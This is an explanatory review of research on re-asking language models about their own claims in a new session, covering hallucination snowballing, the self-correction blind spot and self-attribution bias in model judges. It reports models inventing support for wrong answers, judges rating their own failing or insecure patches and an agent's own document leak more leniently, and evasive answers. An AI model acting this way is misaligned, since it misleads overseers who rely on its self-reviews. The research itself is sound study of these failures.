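# Re-asking a model about its own claims in a new session, and the bias of models that judge their own work

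## What re-asking in a new session is meant to test

Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce false claims that read as fluently as true ones. In fresh-context re-asking, a tester shows the model one of these claims in a new session, without saying who made it, and asks whether it is true. Researchers have used versions of this procedure since at least 2023, mostly to find out whether a model that made an error could have detected it.

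In an early example from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then a leading model, whether 10733 is prime. GPT-4 wrongly answered that it is not, claiming that it factors into 3 × 3577, which is actually 10731. A calculator is enough to show that the answer is false, but the transcript doesn't show whether GPT-4 was unable to tell that 3 does not divide 10733, or was able to but didn't use that ability in its answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked in a new session whether 10733 is divisible by 3, yes or no, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

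### Could not, or did not

The two failures need different fixes. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated them in three small open models in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact). They asked a model each trivia question six times, counted the model as knowing the answer if all six attempts were right and as lacking it if none were, and set aside the cases in between. Then they changed the text around the question, for instance by placing a few wrongly answered questions before it. The models now missed between 4% and 24% of the questions they had answered correctly all six times. Some of these errors occurred even when the added text was only an instruction to be factual and precise.

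Simhi and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to answer factually regardless of any problems in the surrounding text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and the setting, but never more than about 3% of the errors they made because they didn't know it. A different prompt may therefore be enough when a model has a fact and misapplies it, but a model that lacks the fact needs a reference source or should decline to answer.

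The difference matters for judging a model's intellectual honesty as well as for choosing a repair. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether models lie under pressure, call a model inaccurate when what it believes is false. They call it lying when the model states something other than what it believes and intends the listener to accept it. "Belief" here means the answer a model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise, and implies nothing about an inner life. On these definitions, a model can be wrong about many things and still be honest throughout. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence, but warns that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. A reader of the transcript about 10733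 has the model's statement but no belief to compare it with, and re-asking in a new session supplies a candidate for that belief.

A model that fails to correct a falsehood it could have caught has not necessarily lied. Zhang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's first word, "No", committed it to that answer and that it then produced a factorisation to fit, which would involve no intent to deceive. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) includes candour about the limits of one's knowledge and a disposition to revise beliefs among its virtues, and treats both as matters of reliable behaviour, regardless of what happens inside the system. By that standard, a model that could catch its own falsehood but lets it stand falls short of intellectual honesty in a wider sense, even if it has not lied.

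A model that doesn't know the answer can still say so, so its ignorance doesn't excuse a confident wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises the usual practice of scoring only correctness because it treats models that were wrong with high confidence the same as those that were wrong but expressed suitable doubt.

### Sessions, turns and chance

A session is one conversation with a model, made up of turns, each a message marked as coming from the user or the model. The model writes each reply from its training and the text of the session so far, with no memory of any other session. This holds "whether one second or one year has passed" (Song, 2026, *Cross-Context Review*). So the model that judges the factorisation of 10733 in the second session has no memory of having proposed it.

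That is true of models, but some products built around them work differently. OpenAI explains on its help pages that, with one setting switched on, ChatGPT may bring relevant information from past conversations into new ones. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that even a temporary chat uses saved memories if the user has chosen the personalised kind. Anyone who runs the test by hand in such an app has to turn these features off first.

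Chance is harder to eliminate. Models usually pick each next word by a weighted draw, so two identical sessions can produce different answers. Song had a model review thirty texts, each with five planted errors, and repeated the test under the same conditions for a total of three runs. The model scored 37.2, then 25.0, then 23.7 on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards both finding the planted errors and not reporting spurious ones. If a model affirms a claim in one session and rejects it in another, the change may therefore be due to chance alone.

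In the second session the model acts as a *judge*, a language model asked to score, compare or check a text. The text is *on-policy* if the model under test generated it and *off-policy* if another model or a person wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) varies a text's origin separately from its place in the conversation. Re-asking keeps the origin the same but changes the place, since words the model wrote in its own turn now appear in a user's turn.

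### The procedure and its four forms

The basic test has four steps:

1. Isolate the claim from the answer that contained it.
2. Remove every sign of its source.
3. Open a new session.
4. Ask, in neutral words, whether the claim is true.

The first step, extracting the claim to re-ask, takes judgement. GPT-4's answer contained two false statements, that 10733 is not prime and that 3 divides it, and the second is far easier to check. Rejecting the second showed that GPT-4 could test a proposed factor, but not that it could have determined whether the number is prime. Zhang and colleagues got their claims by having a model list the factors named in each answer, and they checked thirty of these extractions by hand. Neutral wording also matters, because "Is this true?" and "What is wrong with this?" invite different replies. Ren and colleagues ask their neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no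 matters, add two indirect questions. If the replies conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the point.

The idea of checking a model against itself also comes from work on consistency. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) is based on asking a model for an answer and then asking it whether that answer is correct. Researchers call the mismatch between the answer and the model's judgment of it the generator-validator gap. *RankAlign* (2025) measures this gap across a range of possible answers, by how closely a model's scores when producing them track its scores when checking them. A model can be consistent without being correct, however, because it may affirm its own false answer every time.

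In practice testers vary what they show the model, and four forms are common.

The loosest form of re-asking repeats the question without showing the model its earlier claim. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model in thirty rewordings, under several instructions and five settings for the random draw. If any variant produces the right answer, they class the original error as a "semantic illusion", after the people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. If no variant produces the right answer and no response expresses doubt, they class the error as a "confabulation". This turns the distinction between "could not" and "did not" into a counting rule. Because one right answer is enough for "did not", further rewordings can move an error from "could not" to "did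 not" but never back. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their count of confabulations as an upper limit on the errors where the model could not have answered correctly. With a yes-or-no question such as the one about 10733, enough repetitions would eventually produce a right answer by luck.

A second form, which fits the definition of re-asking most closely, presents only the claim. Its advantage is that neither the original question nor the argument that led to the claim can influence the model's answer. But some claims can't be checked without their context. In another of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another on a given list of flights, and they had to supply the list again for a model to check a single flight.

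Testers can also show the model the whole answer and ask for errors. In Song's method, a new session receives only the finished text, without the conversation that produced it, and is asked to review it for accuracy, internal consistency, fitness for use, possible misreadings and omissions. Showing the whole answer preserves its reasoning, which helps when the fault lies in how two statements fit together. But asking for errors suggests to the reviewer that there are some. Song's reviewer reported an average of 4.5 problems per text, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. The other 3.1 were scored as false alarms, though these could include genuine flaws that Song had not planted.

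Finally, a tester can show the model the claim or answer beside a rival and have it choose. The choice is easy to score, but it shows only which of the two the model ranks higher, and the model may rate both poorly. Khullar and colleagues also point out that a judge may have good reason to favour its own answers, because a stronger model's answers are more often right.

### What the second answer supports

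If a model rejects its own false claim when asked again in a new session, it had some ability to detect the error that it did not use before. If it endorses the claim again, the natural reading is that it could not detect the error.

Both a rejection and a repeated endorsement can mislead. A model may reject a claim for reasons other than knowledge, such as chance or a tendency to find fault with whatever a user presents, so the test needs controls, including true claims. It may also endorse a claim again because of self-preference, a bias towards its own text, even when nothing in the session identifies the author.

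A model's rejection of its own claim is more informative when the model also gives the correct answer. GPT-4 told Zhang and colleagues that John P. Hale, a senator from New Hampshire, had attended the University of Pennsylvania. When asked in a new session whether Pennsylvania was Hale's university, it said no and correctly named Bowdoin. Guessing would get a yes-or-no question right half the time, but it would rarely produce the name of the right college.

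When a model endorses a false claim again in a new session, this is only limited evidence that it lacks the information to see the error. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, the philosopher Eno Agolli (2026) distinguishes between information that a system contains, information that it uses in reaching and keeping its conclusions, and information available to it when it assesses those conclusions. Re-asking draws on the last of these. Agolli describes work in which Orgad and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal states to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the classifier reached 0.85 on one set of questions, and asking the model itself reached 0.74. So a model can contain signs of an error that it does not report even when asked directly, and saying that it "could not" see the error has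 to mean that it could not when asked in this way. Kim and colleagues likewise grant that nobody can verify from outside whether a model truly possesses a piece of knowledge. Agolli adds that a model's negative verdict on its own reasoning can also be wrong. The tester therefore has to know from some other source that the claim is false before counting the model's rejection of it as seeing an error.

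### The same test on people

Psychologists had already tried something similar on people. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), online participants answered five short logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the attributed answer and argument were actually the participant's own, and the reminder of their earlier answer showed a different answer.

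Among participants who did not notice that the argument was their own, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected it. They did so more often when it defended an invalid answer (66% and 69%) than when it defended a valid one (41% and 43%). Earlier in the second experiment, participants had given a quick answer, then had to justify it and could revise it. While justifying their answers, they abandoned 17% of the invalid ones and 13% of the valid ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants could to some extent tell good arguments from bad, but they showed this only when the arguments seemed to come from someone else.

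The parallel with re-asking a model is imperfect. Participants who "rejected" an argument kept the answer that the experimenters had falsely attributed to them, so part of the 56% may reflect loyalty to a supposed earlier choice. A model that sees only a claim has no earlier answer to defend. Loyalty alone would raise the rejection rates for valid and invalid arguments alike, so the gap between those rates is better evidence of discernment than the overall rate. More than four in ten rejected a sound argument of their own, so rejection can be common even when there is no error to find.

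The deception was necessary because people remember what they wrote. When told about the trick afterwards, 53% of participants in the first experiment and 46% in the second said they had noticed it, and Trouche and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. This criterion was generous, since only 32% and 40% of those who claimed to have noticed could say which problem had been altered. People who had solved the problem correctly were also more likely to say they had noticed (64% against 41% in the first experiment, 61% against 30% in the second), so the better solvers are under-represented in the results. The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a post that shares the study's title, concluded that some of the remaining participants were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. The headline percentages thus describe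 108 people in one experiment and 86 in the other, and do not estimate how often people in general would reject their own arguments.

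## How often models reject their own false claims when shown them again

In the 2023 experiment that produced the 10733 example, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims in a new session, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. A later study found that small models corrected only 4% to 11% of their own errors. Most of the difference comes from what the testers showed the models and what they counted as catching an error.

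### The snowballing experiment

Zhang and colleagues built three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. The second asked whether anyone had represented a given US state in the Senate and attended a given college. Each question in the third listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one named city to another. The correct answer was yes for every question in the first set and no for every question in the other two.

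Because the answers were fixed in this way, a model that answered wrongly needed a particular kind of false claim to support its answer. It had to name factors if it called a prime number composite, or a flight missing from the list if it said that a route existed.

ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, began its answers with "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 96% of the time. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong, while GPT-4, considered the better model, got 83% wrong. Both models gave a justification for every wrong answer.

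Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models computing each word in one pass through their network. Theoretical work suggests that one pass isn't enough to determine whether a large enough number is prime, or whether a route exists through a large enough set of flights. (This argument doesn't cover the senator questions.) Some opening words will therefore be wrong, and the model then makes up support for them, as it did with 10733. Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing.

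Zhang and colleagues' leading example is the prime number 9677. GPT-4 said that it was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and the last digits are enough to show the error, since a number ending in 3 times a number ending in 5 must end in 5. When they asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

As with 10733, the question in the new session was much easier than the original one. Proving by trial division that 9677 is prime takes 25 divisions, one for each prime up to its square root (about 98), but ruling out 13 as a factor takes only one.

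The models could answer most of the original questions when they worked through them first. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, ChatGPT's error rate fell from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. GPT-4 still made 58 errors under this instruction, and in 55 of those cases it rejected its own false step when asked about it separately.

The averages of 67% and 87% also hide large differences between the question sets:

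| False claims rejected in a new session | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 396 of 410 (97%) | 417 of 442 (94%) |
| Primes | 125 of 339 (37%) | 346 of 374 (93%) |
| Senators | 98 of 153 (64%) | 323 of 435 (74%) |

(Zhang and colleagues print ChatGPT's senator rate as 68.6%, which doesn't match their own count. With 64% instead, ChatGPT's average would be 66%.) The flight claims were the easiest to check, because the new session supplied the list again and the model only had to check whether one flight was on it. On the primes, ChatGPT rejected fewer than the half of the factors expected by chance, which suggests a leaning towards "yes". Making the models' choice of words more random changed the averages by about two percentage points at most.

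### Whether the models also rejected true claims

Zhang and colleagues re-asked only claims taken from wrong answers. The factors they asked about were all false, and the flights they picked out were all invalid, so a model that always answered no would have scored 100%. ChatGPT scored 37% on the primes, so it did not simply answer no every time, but GPT-4's 93% could reflect correct arithmetic, a tendency to answer no, or both.

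GPT-4 did not reject everything in the senator checks. Each check asked whether the person had represented the state and whether they had attended the college, and the first was sometimes true. In the printed transcripts, GPT-4 confirms that John P. Hale represented New Hampshire and that Willis Smith represented North Carolina. But Zhang and colleagues did not score these replies, and two transcripts are too few to estimate a rate.

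The full transcript about Hale also weakens what looked like a strong example. GPT-4's original answer said that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College and later attended the University of Pennsylvania's law school. The checking question shortened this to whether Pennsylvania was his alma mater. GPT-4 replied that it was Bowdoin, which its first answer had already stated, and was never asked about the law school. Shortening a claim can slightly change its meaning, in which case rejecting the short version isn't quite the same as rejecting the original.

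In the new session, by contrast, GPT-4 repeated its false claim that Willis Smith had attended Dartmouth College. It added that he had graduated in 1917. Zhang and colleagues did not count such cases as snowballing because the model showed no sign that it could recognize the error.

### Checking questions that leave the draft out

The same idea can be used to repair answers. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions to check the draft's facts, answer those questions, and then revise the draft. In the *factored* version, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other questions.

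In one paper's illustration, a model lists Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where each was born, it answers Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg.

Here the model answers an open question without seeing the claim it is checking, so it has nothing to agree with. Its answer is compared with the draft afterwards. This seems to help a little. On questions asking for lists, such as Mexican animated horror films, 22% of the items in the final answers were right when the checking questions were open, and 19% when they were yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a fact in a yes-or-no question whether it was right or wrong. That fits its poor results on the primes, and it means that the wording of a check can lower a rejection rate as well as raise it.

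When asked for people of a given profession born in a given city, Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, produced lists in which about 17% of the names were right. It answered about 70% of the separate checking questions correctly. The two figures measure different tasks, not one task before and after a correction. Making the list means going from a city to its people, while the checking question goes from a person to a birthplace, which is easier to recall. The 70% is also not a rejection rate, because the questions covered right names as well as wrong ones.

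A better test of a fresh context is to compare versions of the method with and without the draft in view. On the easier lists, 29% of the names in the final answers were right when the model could see its draft. Without the draft, 36% were right when the model answered all the checking questions together, and 32% when it answered each one separately (the factored version). On the harder lists, the figures were 15%, 21% and 22%. Hiding the draft helped on both sets of lists, while separating the checking questions made no consistent difference. However, the version that scored 36% on the easier lists also reduced the average number of right names per answer from 0.59 to 0.38.

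Dhuliawala and colleagues scored short biographies by the share of their facts that a reference supported. The factored version raised the score from 55.9 to 63.7. Adding a step in which the model explicitly compared each checking answer with the draft raised it to 71.4. So a model can answer a check correctly and still leave the conflicting error in its draft until a separate step makes it compare the two.

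### The same error in two places

Zhang and colleagues changed both the session and the question between the original answer and the check. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025, since revised), Tsui kept the question and the error the same and changed only where the error appeared.

In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues from the same wrong answer, which is placed at the start of its own turn as though it had just written it. Tsui's simplest example asks for 1 + 1 and gives the answer 3. The model replied that the answer is 2 when the 3 was in the user's message, but when the 3 was in its own turn, it stopped there and left 3 as its answer.

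Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own turn ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

An error counts as corrected if the model then reaches the right final answer. Suppose a model corrects 80 of 100 errors when they are in the user's message and 20 of the same 100 when they are in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. If it corrects no errors in the user's message, Tsui sets the blind spot to zero.

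Because the measure is a ratio, a model that corrects 8 errors in the user's message and 2 in its own turn also scores 75%. This can make comparisons between models misleading. On the hardest of Tsui's three sets of errors, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18.1% in the user's message and 2.0% in its own turn, a blind spot of 89%. On the easiest set, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% and 42.7%, a blind spot of 57%. Claude has the lower score, but its correction rate fell by 57 percentage points when the error was in its own turn, compared with 16 for Llama.

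The easiest set consists of 286 trivial questions like the one about 1 + 1. Another contains 1,313 school-level word problems with worked solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake. The hardest contains 448 solutions in which a language model, not necessarily the model under test, had made a real mistake. Across the three sets, the blind spot averaged 64.5% for 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Individual models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with reasoning mode off, corrected fewer than 1%. Models trained to reason before answering showed little or no blind spot.

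The strength of the design is that if a model corrects an error in the user's message but leaves the identical error in its own turn, ignorance can't be the reason. But moving an error into the user's message attributes it to the user rather than making it anonymous. Somebody who writes "What is 1 + 1? The answer is 3" is inviting a correction, while a finished sentence in the model's own turn gives the model an opportunity to stop. The gap could come from leniency towards the model's own text, from alertness to users' mistakes, or just from a user's message calling for a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the supposed author from the position in the conversation, and limits the conclusions to conversational role.

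A tester would need a third condition, in which nobody asserts the claim, to separate those explanations. Re-asking in a new session comes closer to this, because a question like "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" doesn't commit the user to an answer, although it still comes from the user.

### Why errors in the model's own turn survive

Tsui attributes this to the example conversations that developers use to train chat models. People who write or choose between such examples prefer polished answers, so the examples rarely show an assistant making a mistake and then recovering from it. To check this, Tsui counted words that tend to introduce a correction, such as "However", "Hold on" and "Hmm". In five widely used collections of ordinary training conversations, the typical example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large collections of text generated by reasoning models,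 the typical example contained 30 in one collection and 170 in the other.

Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 reasoning examples, and its average blind spot fell by 76%. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet on the word problems the share of errors that the model corrected in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The training evidently improved its self-correction in a way that carried over to mathematics. Part of the improvement in the ratio arose because the model became worse at correcting errors in the user's message, with its rate on the same problems falling from 65.2% to 55.6%.

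No training at all may be necessary. Adding the single word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%.

The models' internal states also differ between the two conditions. Tsui recorded the internal state of two small models at the last word of each error and averaged the difference between the two placements. Shifting Llama's state by this average difference, towards the version in which the error was the user's, raised its corrections on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. The 25.8% is still well below the 65.2% Llama corrected when the error really was in the user's message, so this difference in internal state seems to be only part of the mechanism.

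In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical theory in which they treat an error as a small disturbance in the network's internal state. They combine the effects of successive steps of writing into one operator, whose spectral radius, ρ, describes whether applying it repeatedly makes disturbances grow or die away. According to their main theorem, a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. According to another theorem, a word such as "Wait" triggers correction exactly when its relative strength, κ, is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

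The theory is inconsistent. The theorem about "Wait" requires κ to be larger than a threshold, but its proof derives that κ must be *smaller*. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word would pass it, and Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the condition is then vacuous. Yet their main theorem places the blind spot in exactly this range. To reproduce the effect of "Wait", they set ρ to 0.95, where by their own account there is no blind spot to remove.

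The main theorem also does not match Tsui's experiment. Its proof treats an error in the user's message as fixed text and an error in the model's turn as a disturbance that grows while the model writes, but in the experiment the tester supplies both errors in identical words. Petrova and Vejsiu also report blind spots of 61% to 70% in text models trained on demonstrations and 8% to 14% in models trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results). Tsui's training-data explanation would predict that pattern without the theorems.

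### Errors the models had made themselves

The headline figure in Tsui's study, 64.5%, describes how models treat errors that somebody else put in front of them. The study's most important test for re-asking a model about its own claims used wrong answers that three small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had actually given. Tsui showed each model its own wrong answers in a user's message, and the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of question.

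The samples were modest. The lowest rate stands for about 6 errors out of 138 and the highest for about 14 out of 130. Still, the contrast with planted errors is far too large to be an accident of sampling:

| Errors shown in a user's message | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes planted by GPT-4.1 in school-level solutions | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| Genuine mistakes in solutions by language models | 18.1% | 57.6% |
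| The model's own mistakes in mathematics | 9.9% | 6.4% |

The problems also differ in difficulty from row to row, so the table does not isolate the effect of who made the mistake. There is good reason to expect the lowest rates in the bottom row, because the model's own mistakes come from problems it has already failed to solve, and any collection of them is weighted towards what it can't do. A planted mistake is often in a problem the model can solve, so the model can get the right answer by ignoring the faulty solution and starting again.

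Zhang and colleagues also re-asked models about their own false claims, so whether the errors were planted can't explain why ChatGPT and GPT-4 did so much better. The difference comes partly from how the errors arose. Zhang and colleagues' questions led the models to answer hastily in the first word and then invent a reason, and the step-by-step results show that the models could have answered most of those questions correctly. The mathematical errors in Tsui's sample came from worked solutions, where the model had already had room to reason.

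The scoring was also much stricter. A model can reject "13 is a factor of 9677" by answering "no", but to get credit for catching an error in Tsui's test, it had to find what was wrong in a whole solution and then finish the problem correctly. A model that said the solution was wrong but then gave another wrong answer scored nothing. These models could therefore reject well over 10.8% of their own errors if asked only whether the solution was right.

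The difficulty of the problems explains some of the rest. When Tsui excluded two sources of especially hard problems, including olympiad questions, the rates on one collection of mathematical errors rose from 6.1–9.9% to 10.5–12.5%. The strength of the models must matter too, but Tsui ran this part of the study only on small models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Tsui reads the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. This is reasonable, though a few of the catches may have come from new attempts that succeeded by luck. The remaining errors are ambiguous, because when a model fails to repair its own solution, it may lack the knowledge, or the faulty steps in the solution may have misled it.

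What a tester re-asks can therefore matter as much as which model they use. A tester who asks about a single factor, date or flight from an answer is doing much the same as Zhang and colleagues, and can expect many rejections. Pasting in a page of reasoning and hoping the model will correct it is much closer to Tsui's test.

### Results with the models of 2026

The models in the 2023 experiment are out of date, and today's leading models usually reason before they answer, which should prevent many mistakes like the one about 9677. Snowballing still occurs, at least in small open models. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that an unsupported claim was between 1.08 and 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and that this factor was higher in larger models. Chakrabarti did not ask the models about their claims again.

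*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) comes closest to a repetition with current models. Zyskind asked six models, three from OpenAI's GPT-6 family and three from Anthropic's Claude 5 family, whether anyone had already studied a given research question. The models often exaggerated how far a paper they cited had answered it. Zyskind counted a claim as wrong if the model said a paper answered the question, or differed from it in one main respect, when a separate grader found that the paper differed in several.

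The models then assessed the cited papers again in separate checks. On invented questions that differed substantially from published work, they rejected 120 of their 138 wrong claims, or 87%. On questions closer to published work, they kept 230 of their 245 correct claims, or 94%. The 2023 experiment had no count of the correct claims that models kept.

The rejection rate equals GPT-4's by coincidence, because the tests differ. Zyskind's checks nearly always included the full text of the cited paper, and a model that changes its verdict after reading the paper may have learned something from it. The 87% therefore includes both false claims the model could have rejected using what it already knew and false claims it could reject only after reading the paper.

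Zyskind also asked each model whether 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers had already been studied. Each model gave an ordinary answer in one session and only a yes or no in another, with the same search results in both. GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied when it had to say yes or no, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. GPT-6-Sol, another OpenAI model, answered one such question with "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open", but said no when asked for one word.

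The six models' yes-or-no judgments were between 89% and 99% accurate on a wider set of questions, some studied and some not, with both kinds weighted equally. A general tendency to say no therefore doesn't explain the gap between their judgments and their ordinary answers. Across 22 models that all read the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap. However, most of the ordinary answers were evasive rather than flatly false, so the comparison shows models failing to state what they can judge, which is a milder fault than asserting something they would reject.

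Zyskind's 138 wrong claims and 245 correct ones came from different kinds of question, so a model could score well on both by responding to the kind of question rather than the claim's truth. In a smaller test that drew right and wrong claims from the same set of questions, the models rejected 21 of 26 wrong claims and 3 of 12 correct ones. With only 12 correct claims, the true rate of mistaken rejections could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

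## How an answer left in view makes a model stand by it

In the original conversation, a model's earlier answer appears in a turn marked as its own. A new session removes that answer, along with the question and any reasoning that led to it. Tsui's test of the self-correction blind spot counted how often models fixed an error in their own turn. Other experiments asked models to rate a piece of work or to choose again, which shows whether a visible answer also changes their judgement.

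Earlier replies influence later ones in everyday use too. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a user asked for code using UMAP, a data-mapping technique, and three turns later asked for another, t-SNE, instead. With the old code in view, the model reused its distance measure, which introduced a bug. When Huang and colleagues removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

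They also shortened or removed earlier replies across many recorded conversations and had GPT-5 compare the results. One-sentence summaries often worked as well as the full replies, or better. Deleting the whole conversation, including the user's messages, made the answers much worse. In the main tests, the earlier replies came from chat logs and not from the models being tested, so the results apply to text marked as the model's turn, whoever wrote it.

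### One patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues studied the effects of position and authorship using computer code. They had models write patches (sets of code changes) for problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues reported in open-source software projects. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model, Llama 70B, had failed to solve, so that faulty patches would be plausible. Each problem's official tests, rather than a model's opinion, determined whether a patch worked.

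The models rated the patches for correctness on a ten-point scale, where 9 or 10 meant a patch should pass all the tests. In the same-turn format, the model wrote a patch and then rated it in a single reply to one message. In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the new-session format, the patch appeared in the user's message, introduced only as "a proposed code patch". This last format is fresh-context re-asking applied to a whole answer, with a rating instead of a yes or no.

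For each patch, Khullar and colleagues calculated

shift = rating in the model's own turn − rating in a new session

If the shift tends to be positive, the model has a self-attribution bias. A preference for a particular style of code can't produce the shift, because both ratings are of the same code. Changes to the wording of the new-session request, such as adding "judge this fairly", made little difference. Stating outright who wrote the patch usually moved ratings by no more than half a point.

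The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, released in 2024 and 2025. (The paper lists eleven, but its ranking omits GPT-4o.) Every model showed the bias on some tasks but not all.

### Failing patches gained the most

A judge that rates everything too highly can still be useful if it rates good work higher than bad. Khullar and colleagues measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half.

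AUROC was 0.99 in a new session, 0.92 when the patch was in a previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same turn. Out of 100 pairs of one passing and one failing patch, the judge would therefore rate the failing patch as better in about 1 pair in a new session, 8 when the patch was in a previous turn, and 11 when it was in the same turn.

AUROC fell because the model raised the ratings of its own failing patches more than those of its passing ones. Adding one point to every rating would have kept the patches in the same order and left AUROC unchanged. Part of the reason may be that good patches had less room to rise, since a patch already rated 9 out of 10 can gain only one point. Whatever the reason, a developer who accepts every patch above a certain rating would accept more faulty ones.

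It is not entirely clear which model produced these figures. In the caption to their plot of the ratings, Khullar and colleagues write that GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code for comparison, but in the text they name Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge in both cases. The caption is more specific, so the drop from 0.99 to 0.92 and 0.89 is probably GPT-5's. Either way, all three figures come from the same judge.

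The uncertainty matters more for the comparison with code written by others, where AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patch was in the judge's own turn. If the caption is right, GPT-5 wrote the code in both cases and only the judge changed, so Claude Sonnet 4 may be less prone to the bias than GPT-5.

Some shifts were large enough to reverse a decision. In one test, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, the models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave its own leak of a confidential document a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new session, but 0 when the leak appeared as something it had just done. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

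Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security of code, and found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Although this test covered only one model and one task, it suggests a limit to Tsui's finding that models trained to reason had little or no blind spot. A model may be able to fix its own mistake when it continues working, yet still rate the same work too generously when asked for a score.

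### Whether the author matters

Khullar and colleagues also had each model rate patches by every other model, both in a new session and with the patch placed in the judge's own previous turn. Placing a patch there raised its rating most when the judge had written it. Ratings of other models' patches usually changed little.

This suggests that position alone is not enough and that the models somehow detected their own work. But in an appendix, Khullar and colleagues write that they told the judge when a patch came from a different model. If they did so throughout, the stated author changed along with the real one, and a judge could have treated its own patches differently without recognising anything in the code.

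A test with essays avoids this problem. Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge how harmful fixed essays were. The models had not written the essays, but some were presented as the judge's own. In the paper's ranking, only three of the ten models became more lenient on average. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest shift towards leniency, at 0.74 points, while Gemma 3 27B became 2.42 points harsher. Khullar and colleagues nevertheless describe lenient shifts as more common than harsh ones in the accompanying text. Models did become more lenient in some cases when judging risky computer actions taken by others, so the position of a text can matter even when the judge did not write it.

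Because the effect is weak with text by others, testing a judge on such text may not show whether it can review its own work. A model might accurately rate a fixed set of faulty patches that a developer places in its turn, yet be much more lenient towards patches it writes itself.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

A rating can rise without changing any decision. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues studied decisions directly. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The model was right about three times in four. A second prompt repeated the question and let the model choose again.

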